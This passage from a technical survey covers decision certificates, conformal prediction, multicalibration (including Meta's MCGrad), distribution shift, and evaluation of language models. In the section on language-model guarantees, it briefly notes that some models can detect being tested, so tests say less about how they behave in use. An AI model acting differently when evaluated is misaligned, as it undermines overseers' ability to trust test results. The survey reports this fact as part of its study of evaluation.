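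This limit is always above C, so a manager who cared only about the worst case would never adopt anything. The benefit comes when certificates are often low. Andrews and Chen show that the expected loss is also at most α plus the average of the smaller of the certificate and C. If half of the certificates are 0.1 and the rest are above 0.3, this limit is 0.05 + (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25.

The 5% applies to all recommendations, including those the manager turns down. An analyst could issue a certificate of 1 for 95% of datasets and 0 for the other 5%, chosen at random. These certificates are valid because no loss is larger than 1, but the manager would adopt only the recommendations certified at 0, and all of those certificates could be wrong. The limit of 0.335 still holds only because the manager adopts so rarely. A manager who adopts one recommendation in ten can't rule out that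 half of the adopted certificates fail.

Some managers will also have their own view of how good the recommendations are. Andrews and Chen consider a manager who weighs that view against the worst case and expects higher certificates to go with higher losses. If this manager adopts at all, the best rule is to always adopt when the certificate is at most C. Above C, the manager should adopt with a probability that eventually falls as the certificate rises. They should never adopt when the certificate is above the point where they expect the recommendation to lose as much as the default.

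### Routing queries among language models

Routing services send each query to one of many language models and have only noisy estimates of the models' quality. Andrews and Chen used scores published in August 2026 by Arena, a leaderboard based on users' choices between pairs of answers. On its scale, a lead of 4 points means users prefer the leading model's answer about 50.6% of the time. Higher scores are better, so a certificate here is a lower bound.

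An analyst can choose the model with the highest estimate and then calculate a lower bound for it, or calculate a lower bound for every model and choose the model with the highest bound. Suppose model A has an estimated payoff of 100 with a standard error of 10, and model B has 95 with a standard error of 4. With 87 models and independent normal errors, lower bounds that hold for all the models at once with 95% probability are about 3.2 standard errors below the estimates. The bounds are then 68 for A and 82 for B, so B has the better guarantee.

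When only quality counted, every method chose Claude Fable among all 394 models and Kimi K3 among the 218 non-proprietary ones, and the certificates within each group differed by at most 4 points. Andrews and Chen then subtracted a penalty for price. They estimated from market shares that users would pay $9.24 more per million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) to gain 100 points. Among non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 now had the highest estimate, but Mimo 2.5's was nearly as high and had a much smaller standard error. Methods that compared lower bounds chose Mimo 2.5 and gave a better certificate than those that certified GLM 5.3.

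This result depends on the price penalty. Every method chose GLM 5.3 when the penalty was halved and Mimo 2.5 when it was doubled. The certificates treat the $9.24 as exact, although its confidence interval runs from $5.63 to $14.53. They also assume that errors are independent across models, because Andrews and Chen didn't have the correlations. They apply to scores among Arena's voters, so a service whose users ask different questions would need its own data.

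### Reconciling two analyses of a housing programme

In an experiment in the Seattle area, researchers helped low-income families with housing vouchers move to neighbourhoods where children's prospects seemed best. They used noisy estimates to choose roughly the top third of neighbourhoods. In 2024, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey found that the chosen neighbourhoods were significantly better on average than those where voucher holders lived. But in the same year, Mogstad and colleagues could not confidently place any of the 397 neighbourhoods in the true top third using the data.

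Andrews and Chen show that these findings answer different decision problems. The first applies if families spread evenly over the recommended neighbourhoods. The second applies to the worst case, in which every family moves from the best neighbourhood left off the list to the worst one on it. An intermediate approach is to assume that families spread over at least some fraction of the neighbourhoods and take the worst case under that assumption.

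If families start where voucher holders live and spread evenly over the whole list, the certified gain is 4.0 percentiles in the children's later income rank. The certified gain stays positive as long as families spread over at least 45% of the list. In the experiment, they moved to 46 of the 132 recommended neighbourhoods, or about 35%, and at that level the certified gain is slightly negative. If the starting points can also be the worst possible, families would have to spread over at least 80% of the list. The case for the programme therefore depends partly on an assumption about where families move, which better estimates of neighbourhood quality can't justify.

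### Losses with no upper limit

The adoption rule needs a largest possible loss, since the loss from a failed certificate could otherwise be arbitrarily large. For losses that are never negative but have no upper limit, Andrews and Chen use a different certificate, which requires the average of L/R to be at most 1. If a manager adopts only when R is at most C, the loss never exceeds C times the larger of L/R and 1. The average of that larger number is at most 2, so the expected loss is at most 2C. With C = 0.3 this bound is 0.6, much weaker than 0.335, but it holds even when rare losses are enormous.

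The analyst constructs these certificates from e-values. An e-value is the payout of a $1 bet against a particular value of θ, with an average payout of at most $1 if that value is true. A large payout is evidence against the value. The analyst divides each action's loss at θ by the payout against θ, so values that the data contradict count for less, and then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case result. In the routing example, this gave a certificate of 7.3 points of regret for Claude Fable, compared with 20.5 for the 95% certificate. The 7.3-point certificate limits an average ratio rather than the probability of a larger loss, so the smaller number is not a stronger guarantee.

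### Conformal prediction

The nurses' certificate limits their average loss over a group, but a doctor with one patient may want a limit for that patient. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes for each new case, with a guarantee about how often the sets contain the true outcome.

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and gives a probability to each of four conditions. In the common version, split conformal prediction, the hospital sets aside 99 patients with known diagnoses who weren't in the training data. For each patient, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true condition, so a high number means the model did badly. For 90% coverage, it uses the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers as a cut-off. If this is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every condition with a probability of at least 0.15.

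The reasoning assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 99 patients and the new one is equally likely. The new patient's number is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%, and in that case the set contains the true condition. The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model produces large sets.

The coverage is marginal, meaning it is averaged over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that the sets could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as the others make up for it. If the under-25s are 5% of patients, 95% coverage among the rest is enough to reach 90% overall. The 90% is also averaged over possible choices of the 99 patients, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical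 Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky choice can lead to poor coverage. With 99 patients, a hospital's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

Patients would prefer 90% coverage for people exactly like them, but no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If a patient's exact combination of age, history and readings appears nowhere in the data, we can't rule out any outcome for that patient unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Barber and colleagues cite a proof that, when features vary continuously and the outcome is a number such as blood pressure, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length for almost every patient.

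A weaker goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A hospital can reach it by requiring 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this, and the resulting intervals are very wide. A method can achieve coverage for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance, as with multicalibration, but this takes more data. A hospital can also measure how uneven the coverage is, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software for this.

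### Choosing an action from a prediction set

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, studied how a cautious user should act on such sets. In their X-ray example, the payoffs are:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
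| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the model gives a patient a 70% chance of pneumonia, 20% of COVID-19, 6% of lung opacity and 4% of being normal. The plug-in response is antibiotics, with an expected payoff of 7.9 compared with 7.3 for more tests. With the cut-off above, the prediction set contains pneumonia and COVID-19. For these two conditions, the payoff could be as low as 3 with antibiotics but would be at least 7 with more tests, so the cautious choice is more tests. This minimum holds whenever the set contains the true condition, and across all patients such minimums hold at least 90% of the time.

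Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is minimax optimal for a user who knows only the sets and their coverage, and who wants the highest average minimum that holds with the stated probability. They also prove the converse, that any best policy for such a user is a worst-case choice over some collection of prediction sets. Andrews and Chen later found essentially the same argument independently. The best sets depend on the payoffs, and their coverage deliberately varies between patients. They leave more risk uncovered for patients where covering it would lower the minimum most.

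On a database of chest X-rays, the plug-in response to a calibrated model chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced that share to below 10% at 98% coverage, while lowering the average payoff by less than 5%. The calibration and test patients were a random split of one database, so they were exchangeable by construction.

If doctors operate on 4% of patients, a 95% guarantee over all patients can hold even when every operation turns out worse than the stated minimum. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the minimum to hold with the stated probability among the patients who receive each action. This resembles decision calibration, but for users who want to avoid bad outcomes rather than get the best average. On the X-ray data, the paper's method was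 the only one tested that met the 95% target for every action, though its minimums were slightly lower. Its sets contained 3.4 of the four conditions on average, compared with 3.3 for the earlier method. Sets that large do little to narrow the diagnosis, but the doctor still gets a recommended action and a minimum for how well it should turn out.

### Is coverage what users need?

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that coverage may matter less to users than the quality of their decisions. A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so someone who wants the best average result has no single best way to use it. The paper also notes that some medical papers mistake marginal coverage for a guarantee about the individual patient.

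When the nurses act on prediction sets, the coverage level, rather than their losses, determines the risk at which they check a patient. With the same cut-off of 0.85, the set for a patient with a 17% risk contains both "ill" and "well", and a cautious nurse checks because skipping could lose 4. At a risk of 12%, the set contains only "well", and the nurse skips. The nurses therefore check patients with a risk of at least 15%, although their losses imply a threshold of 20%. If the hospital asked for higher coverage and the cut-off rose to 0.98, they would check everyone with a risk of at least 2%, though at that risk checking loses 0.98 on average and skipping loses 0.08.

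*Marginally Useful* (2026) adds a statistical objection. When split conformal prediction is judged as a probability forecast by the logarithmic score, which rewards giving a high probability to the outcome that occurs, it has a disadvantage that no amount of data removes.

Part of the reply is that the two sides have different users in mind. Kiyani and colleagues agree that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average outcome, and recommend prediction sets for those who need to avoid bad outcomes in all but a small fraction of cases. Even for these users, the guarantee does not limit how bad the remaining cases are. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) returns to averages by finding the decision rule with the lowest expected loss in the worst situation consistent with the coverage guarantee.

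Another reply is that people do use the sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experimental evidence for this. Hullman and colleagues consider the effects in such experiments small. Sets had their largest advantage over a list of the model's top guesses with their probabilities on images unlike the training data, where people using sets were only 4 percentage points more accurate.

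The objection seems right for a nurse or doctor who has calibrated probabilities and knows how bad each outcome would be, because a set leaves out information they need. Sets are more useful when the probabilities are unreliable, or when the user has a firm limit on how often bad outcomes may occur.

### What each bound assumes about the data

| Bound | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The nurses' certificate of 0.74 | Past patients are independent and come from the same population as future ones |
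| Certificates for language models | Errors are normal and independent across models, with known standard errors |
| Certificates for the housing programme | The same for neighbourhoods, plus a minimum spread of families |
| Expected loss of at most C + α(1 − C) | The certificate is valid, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the default's loss is known |
| Expected loss of at most 2C | The average of L/R is at most 1, and losses are never negative |
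| Conformal coverage | Calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable |
| Minimum payoff from a prediction set | The same, and the action doesn't change the outcome |

The last assumption fails if a bedside check prevents the illness. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) deals with this by using a separate prediction set for the outcome under each action.

Exchangeability does not restrict the training data, so a hospital can buy a model trained anywhere and calibrate the sets on its own patients, without relying on the developer's account of the training. But the guarantee no longer holds if the hospital's laboratory later changes its test kit, or if the developer updates the model and nobody recalibrates the sets. Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. The calibration cases can be reweighted if it is known how the population has changed, or the cut-off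 can be adjusted after each error if the outcomes are learned soon enough to respond.

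## Experiments on benchmark data and in production systems

Conformal prediction sets aside some patients to choose its cut-off, and many multicalibration methods hold back part of the training data to correct a finished model. The developer could instead use those cases to train a better model. Experiments can show whether the correction is worth the data it uses, and how far a good result on one population carries over to another.

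### When ordinary training is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. Five were tabular (income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical visits), two contained images and two contained text. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women. On the tabular data, they held back between 5% and 100% of the training cases for multicalibration.

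The researchers tested the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family of algorithms based on two-player games against ordinary training and older recalibration methods. One older method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the value of the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. For the medical data, the table gives the worst group's calibration error, smoothed over neighbouring scores.

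| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration | Game-based multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

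The first three models were already fairly well calibrated, and multicalibration gave them no statistically significant improvement. The other three improved, though isotonic regression achieved most of the gain for naive Bayes without any tuning.

The original algorithm has an error of 0.104 and an accuracy of 83.5% in every row, compared with 86.4% accuracy for the ordinary neural network. We would expect this if the best settings gave all of the data to the correction and left none for the model underneath. About 83% of people in this dataset have the more common outcome, so predicting it for everybody would have been almost as accurate.

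Results were better on other data. On the mortgage data, multicalibration lowered the worst-group error of the first three kinds of model by 0.03 to 0.07. The neural network's worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data was used for the correction, but its accuracy was highest when 10% was used. Choosing the lower error reduced accuracy by about 2 points. On images and text, the original algorithm improved results for the worst group in five of six experiments. For one network used to detect tumours in images of tissue, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

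The size of the datasets probably explains part of this pattern. Hansen and colleagues note that the original algorithm's guarantee typically requires on the order of 1/(α⁴λ^1.5) cases, where α is the permitted error and λ is the width of the score bands. For α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, that is about five million cases, ignoring constants, while the largest tabular dataset had 200,000. The experiments are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they are evidence against advising every developer to apply the algorithm.

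### Newer methods and a simpler rival

Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable view of ordinary training in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*. Their method fits a collection of small decision trees to the errors of a finished model, without sorting scores into bands. The trees use the model's score and each case's group memberships as features. Each tree makes at most two successive splits, so it can pick out cases in a given group with a score above a given level.

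The method was tested on six tasks. It reduced the worst-group calibration error from 0.291 to 0.089 in classifying skin lesions from photographs, and from 0.282 to 0.087 in predicting whether a person's income was above $50,000. On the income task, however, a single linear model that corrected only each group's average error reached 0.094, and the difference from 0.087 is smaller than the variation between runs. On the skin images, the linear model reached only 0.169, so the more detailed method was clearly better there.

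The comparison with ordinary training was also more favorable to the corrections than in the 2024 study. Jin and colleagues started from linear models for tabular data, and the corrections used calibration data that the starting model never saw. In the 2024 study, Hansen and colleagues gave all methods the same total amount of data, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

A theorem guarantees that the new method's multicalibration error is at most √(e + r) if running the method a second time could lower the squared error by at most e and rounding the scores adds r to the squared error. In the six experiments, a second run lowered the squared error on test data by at most 0.0001, which would give a bound of 0.01 before rounding. But the theorem needs the largest improvement that any set of trees could have made, which the software may not have found.

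Gibbs and Tibshirani tested omniprediction directly by measuring how much worse a single score was than the best rule for each user. Their simulation shows why one score can fall short. The only feature takes the values 0.05, 0.45 and 0.85, where the outcome has probability 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, respectively. A user who acts when the probability is above 0.75 wants to act only at the middle value, but a linear rule can't select that value alone, so the best one also acts at the rare value 0.05. For a user who acts when the probability is above 0.35, the best linear rule doesn't act at 0.05. To follow both rules, the prediction at 0.05 would have to be both above 0.75 and at most 0.35.

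They compared three ways of combining such rules: calibrated multiaccuracy, a two-player game, and their own method of merging the rules directly. Calibrated multiaccuracy had the largest error at every sample size, as they had expected from their theory. The game did better than direct merging with little data, and the two were nearly equal with more data.

The second experiment used forecasts from a competition to predict sales at ten Walmart stores. The task was to give the probability that a store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. Gibbs and Tibshirani chose the best of 43 competitors' forecasts for each threshold using data from day 7, combined them using day 14, and tested the result on day 21. Calibrated multiaccuracy again did worst, behind even the best single competitor's forecast, which had no omniprediction guarantee.

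The experiments used practical versions of the algorithms. The proofs for calibrated multiaccuracy and direct merging require fresh data at each stage, but the researchers reused all the data because splitting it would have left too little for each stage. They also reported each method at its best-performing setting. The results therefore support the ranking of the methods but not the particular bounds.

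### How MCGrad works

The largest test of multicalibration outside research datasets comes from Meta. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the company uses on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million corrected predictions per second.

MCGrad relies on gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. It starts from a finished model and works in rounds:

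1. Split the data into a training part and a validation part.
2. Train boosted trees on the features together with the current prediction, and add their output to the prediction's log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).
3. Multiply the result by the constant that gives the lowest log loss on the training part. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
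4. Measure the log loss on the validation part. If it has fallen, return to step 2 with the new prediction as a feature. Otherwise, discard the last round and stop.
5. Repeat the successful number of rounds using all of the data.

This procedure is linked to multicalibration because it includes the prediction as a feature. A tree can then isolate, for example, patients over 60 with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. If these patients fall ill more often than predicted, raising their scores lowers the log loss. The user names only the features to protect, such as age and country, and the trees find the groups.

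One round may not be enough, because each correction changes the scores. If the scores of the patients over 60 rise from 0.25 to 0.35, these patients join others who already had a score of 0.35, and the combined group may need its own correction. On four of the largest public datasets, MCGrad ran for 20 to 35 rounds.

With early stopping, MCGrad returns the original predictions unchanged if the first round raises the validation loss. To stop the trees from making extreme predictions based on too few cases, it also requires the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in each final branch to be at least 20, where p is a case's score. This takes 80 cases if their scores are 0.5 but about 2,000 if they are 0.01.

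A worst-case analysis of this kind of procedure came later. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, point out that earlier guarantees for MCGrad either averaged over groups or needed restrictive assumptions. They prove a bound for every group in a class, provided that each round finds nearly the best available correction for squared error and that someone rounds the final scores into bands. Suppose there are 100 bands and no available correction could lower the squared error by more than 0.0001. If one correction can raise a group's scores in some bands and lower them in others, the multicalibration error is at most

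√0.0001 + 1/100 = 0.02.

If each correction can change only one band, the first term is 100 times as large and the bound is 1.01, which guarantees nothing. MCGrad minimises log loss, and its software builds trees step by step, with no proof that they are close to the best possible. The theorem helps explain why the design works, but it doesn't give an error bound for any of Meta's models.

### MCGrad on public datasets

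Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public tabular datasets with 11,000 to 3.2 million cases, starting each time from logistic regression. They measured multicalibration with a metric proposed in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) by Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, who are also at Meta. For each group, the metric takes the largest total difference between outcomes and predictions over any range of scores and divides it by the typical size of random variation. It then takes the largest result across groups.

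For example, if 10,000 patients all score 0.2 and 22% fall ill, the difference is 0.02 and the random variation is √(0.2 × 0.8/10,000) = 0.004, so dividing the first by the second gives 5. With only 400 patients, the same difference gives 1, which could easily be chance. Guy and colleagues found that without this adjustment the metric is mostly noise. A high value is strong evidence of an error, but the error may be small.

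The table shows the average reduction in this metric compared with logistic regression.

| Method | Many groups generated from the features | A few groups named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Trees of Jin and colleagues | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad was the best method on 10 of the 11 datasets in the first comparison but on only 5 in the second. The other two methods designed for multicalibration need a list of groups, and they did much better on the groups they were given. MCGrad's main advantage is therefore that it also corrects groups that aren't listed. It was also much faster. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 1,300 for the trees of Jin and colleagues and 5,000 for the original algorithm.

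Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict the 2024 study's findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. The two studies disagree less than this suggests. On the medical data, the smallest of the 11 datasets, MCGrad improved the metric by only 2.8% and came third. Its largest improvement, 93%, was on a dataset with 3.2 million cases, far more than Hansen and colleagues had in any of their tabular datasets.

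MCGrad reduced log loss by 10.4% on average, but some of that improvement may have little to do with calibration. Boosted trees can represent many interactions between features that logistic regression misses unless the developer adds them by hand. Adding the trees to logistic regression produces a more powerful model, which would probably predict better even if calibration weren't the goal.

### MCGrad in production

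That explanation is less convincing for Looper, a Meta platform that trains models and tests them on live traffic. Tax and colleagues tried MCGrad on 27 Looper models, all of which already used boosted trees followed by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn scores into probabilities. In A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system running at the same time, the version with MCGrad was significantly better on 24 of the models, and Meta adopted it for those.

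MCGrad improved calibration, and on most models it also improved the ranking of cases. Platt scaling normally leaves cases in the same order, but MCGrad can change the order by correcting some groups more than others. The researchers measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms. This area rose on 24 of the 27 models and stayed about the same on the other three. Exact figures remain for four recent models, where it rose by between 1.4% and 33.4%.

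On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared each model's results on test data with and without MCGrad, for 120 models in the first period and 65 in the second.

| Result on the second platform | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Models with better log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with better precision-recall area | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Models with better calibration error | 86.0% | 86% |
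| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Log loss, 90th percentile of changes | +0.02% | +1.75% |
| Calibration error, 90th percentile of changes | +7.56% | +26.23% |

The last two rows describe the models that did worst on each measure. In the second period, calibration error rose by at least 26% for about one model in ten. The researchers checked a sample of the bad results and found that most came from engineers' mistakes in setting up the data. Sometimes the training and test cases clearly came from different populations.

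These results are good evidence that MCGrad helps on average, but a worst-case guarantee would allow no exceptions within its class. Even if we treat the 27 Looper models as a random sample of similar models, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 71% to 98%. The production tests measured log loss, ranking and overall calibration, but not calibration within groups, which is the property the theorems are about. A small group could therefore have become worse off while all the reported figures improved.

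Seven of the eight authors work for Meta. Outsiders can rerun the public experiments, since the code is open, but not the production tests. Meta kept the new versions running, which is some evidence that its engineers believed the results, but the tests provide little evidence of how well the method would work at a hospital with a few thousand patients and no equivalent of Looper.

### Does accuracy on one population predict accuracy on another?

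Early stopping checks each round on validation data from the same source as the training data. Tax and colleagues warn that this may not protect a model under concept drift (concept shift over time). A user who knows only how a model performed on one population wants to know what that result implies for the next.

Image recognition provided the first large body of evidence. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two famous collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones too.

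In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern across many more models and changes of population. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original population against its accuracy on a new one, using data that included satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. On a suitable scale, the points often lay close to a straight line, regardless of the type of model or amount of training data.

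The scale is the probit, which turns an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the curve below it. An accuracy of 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose the line for some new population is

probit(new accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(old accuracy) − 0.5.

A model with 84% accuracy on the old population would then have about 66% on the new one, and a model with 97.7% would have about 90%. A 14-point improvement on the old population corresponds to a 25-point improvement on the new one. This helps explain how models can lose a lot of accuracy on a new population while keeping the same ranking.

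Such a line helps a buyer choose between models, but the buyer can't use it to predict the chosen model's accuracy without knowing its slope and position. Estimating those requires cases with known outcomes from the new population, and a buyer with enough of them could test the model directly. Accuracy is also only one loss, and because the nurses act at 0.2 and the doctors at 0.8, two equally accurate models could differ greatly in how well they serve each group.

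### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found weaker relations, including for some artificial distortions of photographs and for tissue images from different hospitals. In their mathematical model, the linear relation appears when a shift rescales the difference between two classes and the random variation around it. The relation can disappear when the shift changes the pattern of that variation, because models that rely on different features then lose different amounts of accuracy.

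Suppose one feature of a scan gives the right diagnosis for 80% of patients in every hospital. A mark left by the first hospital's scanner gives the right diagnosis for 95% of patients there, because staff use that scanner mainly for serious cases. In other hospitals, the mark gives the right diagnosis for only 50% of patients. A model that uses only the mark is therefore 15 percentage points more accurate than one that uses only the feature when tested in the first hospital, but 30 points less accurate in a second.

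In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed that such reversals occur in real datasets. They argued that earlier studies could have missed the reversals because of their choice of models. If every model relies on the scanner's mark to a similar extent, the points can lie close to a line, and the reversal appears only when someone trains models that use other features.

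Results on tabular data give further reason for caution. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations, and found that concept shift was the most common kind. Image benchmarks may be a poor guide for tabular data, because a photograph of a dog usually shows a dog wherever it was taken, while people with the same age and occupation can have quite different incomes in two states.

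Methods with guarantees can help when the shift is of the kind they assume. In *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024) took predictions of how much each person would benefit from a treatment and corrected them to be multiaccurate. They tested this correction in simulations with increasingly large covariate shifts, and in a partly simulated study based on the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme. The correction reduced both the average error and the mean squared error under shift. But they say some other methods use the data more efficiently when the population stays the same. Someone who ranked the methods only by a test on the original population could therefore reject the one that would do better after a shift.

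### Abstaining when the model is unsure

A hospital worried about new kinds of patients might let a model answer only when its confidence is high and pass the remaining cases to a doctor. Researchers call this selective prediction. It works if the model's confidence separates the cases it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and the hospital has it abstain on the 200 about whom it is least confident. If 120 of those 200 predictions are wrong, accuracy on the other 800 patients is 90%. Now suppose the data shift and the model is right about only 600 of 1,000, with 100 of its 200 least confident predictions wrong. Accuracy on the rest is then 62.5%, hardly better than the 60% without abstaining. Even if all 200 of those predictions were wrong, abstaining would raise accuracy only to 75%.

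Experiments suggest that confidence does become less reliable in this way. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested many methods on images, text and tabular ad-click records, shifting the data progressively further from the original population. Accuracy and calibration generally got worse. Recalibrating the models on data from the original population didn't solve the problem, but averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked comparatively well.

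Even without a shift, calibration alone isn't enough. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, divides the gap between a real model and perfect abstention into five sources of error, including poor ranking of cases. Recalibration that keeps cases in the same order can't fix the ranking, because the hospital would still send the same 200 patients to the doctor. Correcting each group separately can change the order. If the model is 90% confident about two groups of patients but is right about 98% of one and 82% of the other, separate corrections would send the second group to the doctor first.

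Abstention can also hurt some groups while the overall figures improve. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that raising the abstention rate sometimes lowers accuracy within a group, because the model is most confident about the cases in that group that it gets wrong. If the group is small in the tested population and large in the next one, an abstention rule that looked safe in the test could do more harm than no rule. Rabanser adds that someone who controls the model can make it look uncertain about chosen people to deny them a service, without lowering its accuracy.

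### What a benchmark can refute

One well-run experiment can refute a general practical claim. The results of Hansen and colleagues refute the claim that multicalibration always improves on ordinary training, and the reversals that Teney and colleagues found refute the claim that the model with the best test score will also be the best elsewhere. Neither result refutes a theorem, because an experiment that breaks a theorem's assumptions cannot test whether the conclusion follows from them.

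Favourable results are harder to generalise. Suppose a method succeeds on all 20 shifts in a benchmark. If these were a random sample of the shifts users will meet, we could be 95% confident that the method fails on at most 14% of all such shifts. But researchers don't choose benchmark shifts at random. They choose them because the data have already been collected, the labels are reliable, or the task is neither too easy nor impossible.

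This choice can even produce accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that would penalise a model for relying on shortcuts such as the scanner's mark. On those benchmarks, ordinary training does well and accuracy stays on the line, but neither result would hold for a user in whose population the shortcut fails.

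## Guarantees and tests for language models

It is harder to tell whether a test resembles later use for a language model than for a risk score. A risk score takes a fixed list of readings and returns one number, whereas a language model accepts any text. A hospital could use the same model to summarise notes, sort patients' messages and answer questions about drugs, and the model's maker may not know about any of these uses. The maker can also replace the model after the hospital has tested it, or run it with different settings. Some models can detect when someone is testing them, which makes a test weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

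### No known population of prompts

Hoeffding's inequality and conformal prediction both need test cases that represent later ones. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that this assumption may have no basis for open-ended conversations. The theorems will hold for a probability distribution defined over all possible prompts, but defining one doesn't show that people's prompts will follow it. Past conversations don't show this either, because what people type next depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the work they are doing. If a hospital adds a button labelled "Explain my test results", the same patients may ask quite different questions the next day.

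Two medical studies illustrate the problem. Draelos and colleagues assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 medical questions from patients and classified 5% to 13% of the answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. This shows that the chatbots can give harmful advice, but not how often they do so in routine use. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources. Some users gave the models incomplete information and others didn't follow good recommendations, problems that a test of the model alone would miss.

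Mukundan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee unless someone justifies the link between the test and the intended use. They want regulators to require explicit boundaries that cover the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions for which there is evidence. A hospital that uses a model only to sort messages into ten departments could test it on a random sample of last month's messages. For a general medical chatbot, they recommend testing a range of plausible scenarios and making narrower claims.

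The risk score also depends on next year's patients resembling last year's, but a hospital can compare the ages and readings of two groups of patients much more easily than anyone can compare two sets of conversations. The theorems about regret avoid this comparison, but they need feedback on each prediction, and most chatbot answers are never checked.

### How much data a certificate needs

Researchers who want a guarantee usually narrow the task to choosing from a list of answers or tools. They then apply selective prediction, which accepts only confident choices, and certify an upper limit on the error rate among the accepted choices.

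Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Available Guardrails* that a valid method may fail to certify a good gate because there is too little data. Suppose an analyst wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of answers are wrong. The analyst counts the mistakes among the answered test cases and calculates the probability of seeing that many or fewer if the true error rate were exactly 10%. The gate passes if this probability is at most 5%. With no mistakes, 29 answers are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. With 179 answers, the gate can make up to 11 mistakes and still pass, and a gate with a true error rate of 5% has about an 80% chance of passing.

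The number of cases needed rises when the certificate has to hold separately for many groups, such as different tools or types of patient. It rises much faster when the true error rate is close to the limit. The table shows how many cases each group needs for an 80% chance of passing.

| Groups | True error rate | Answered cases per group | Total |
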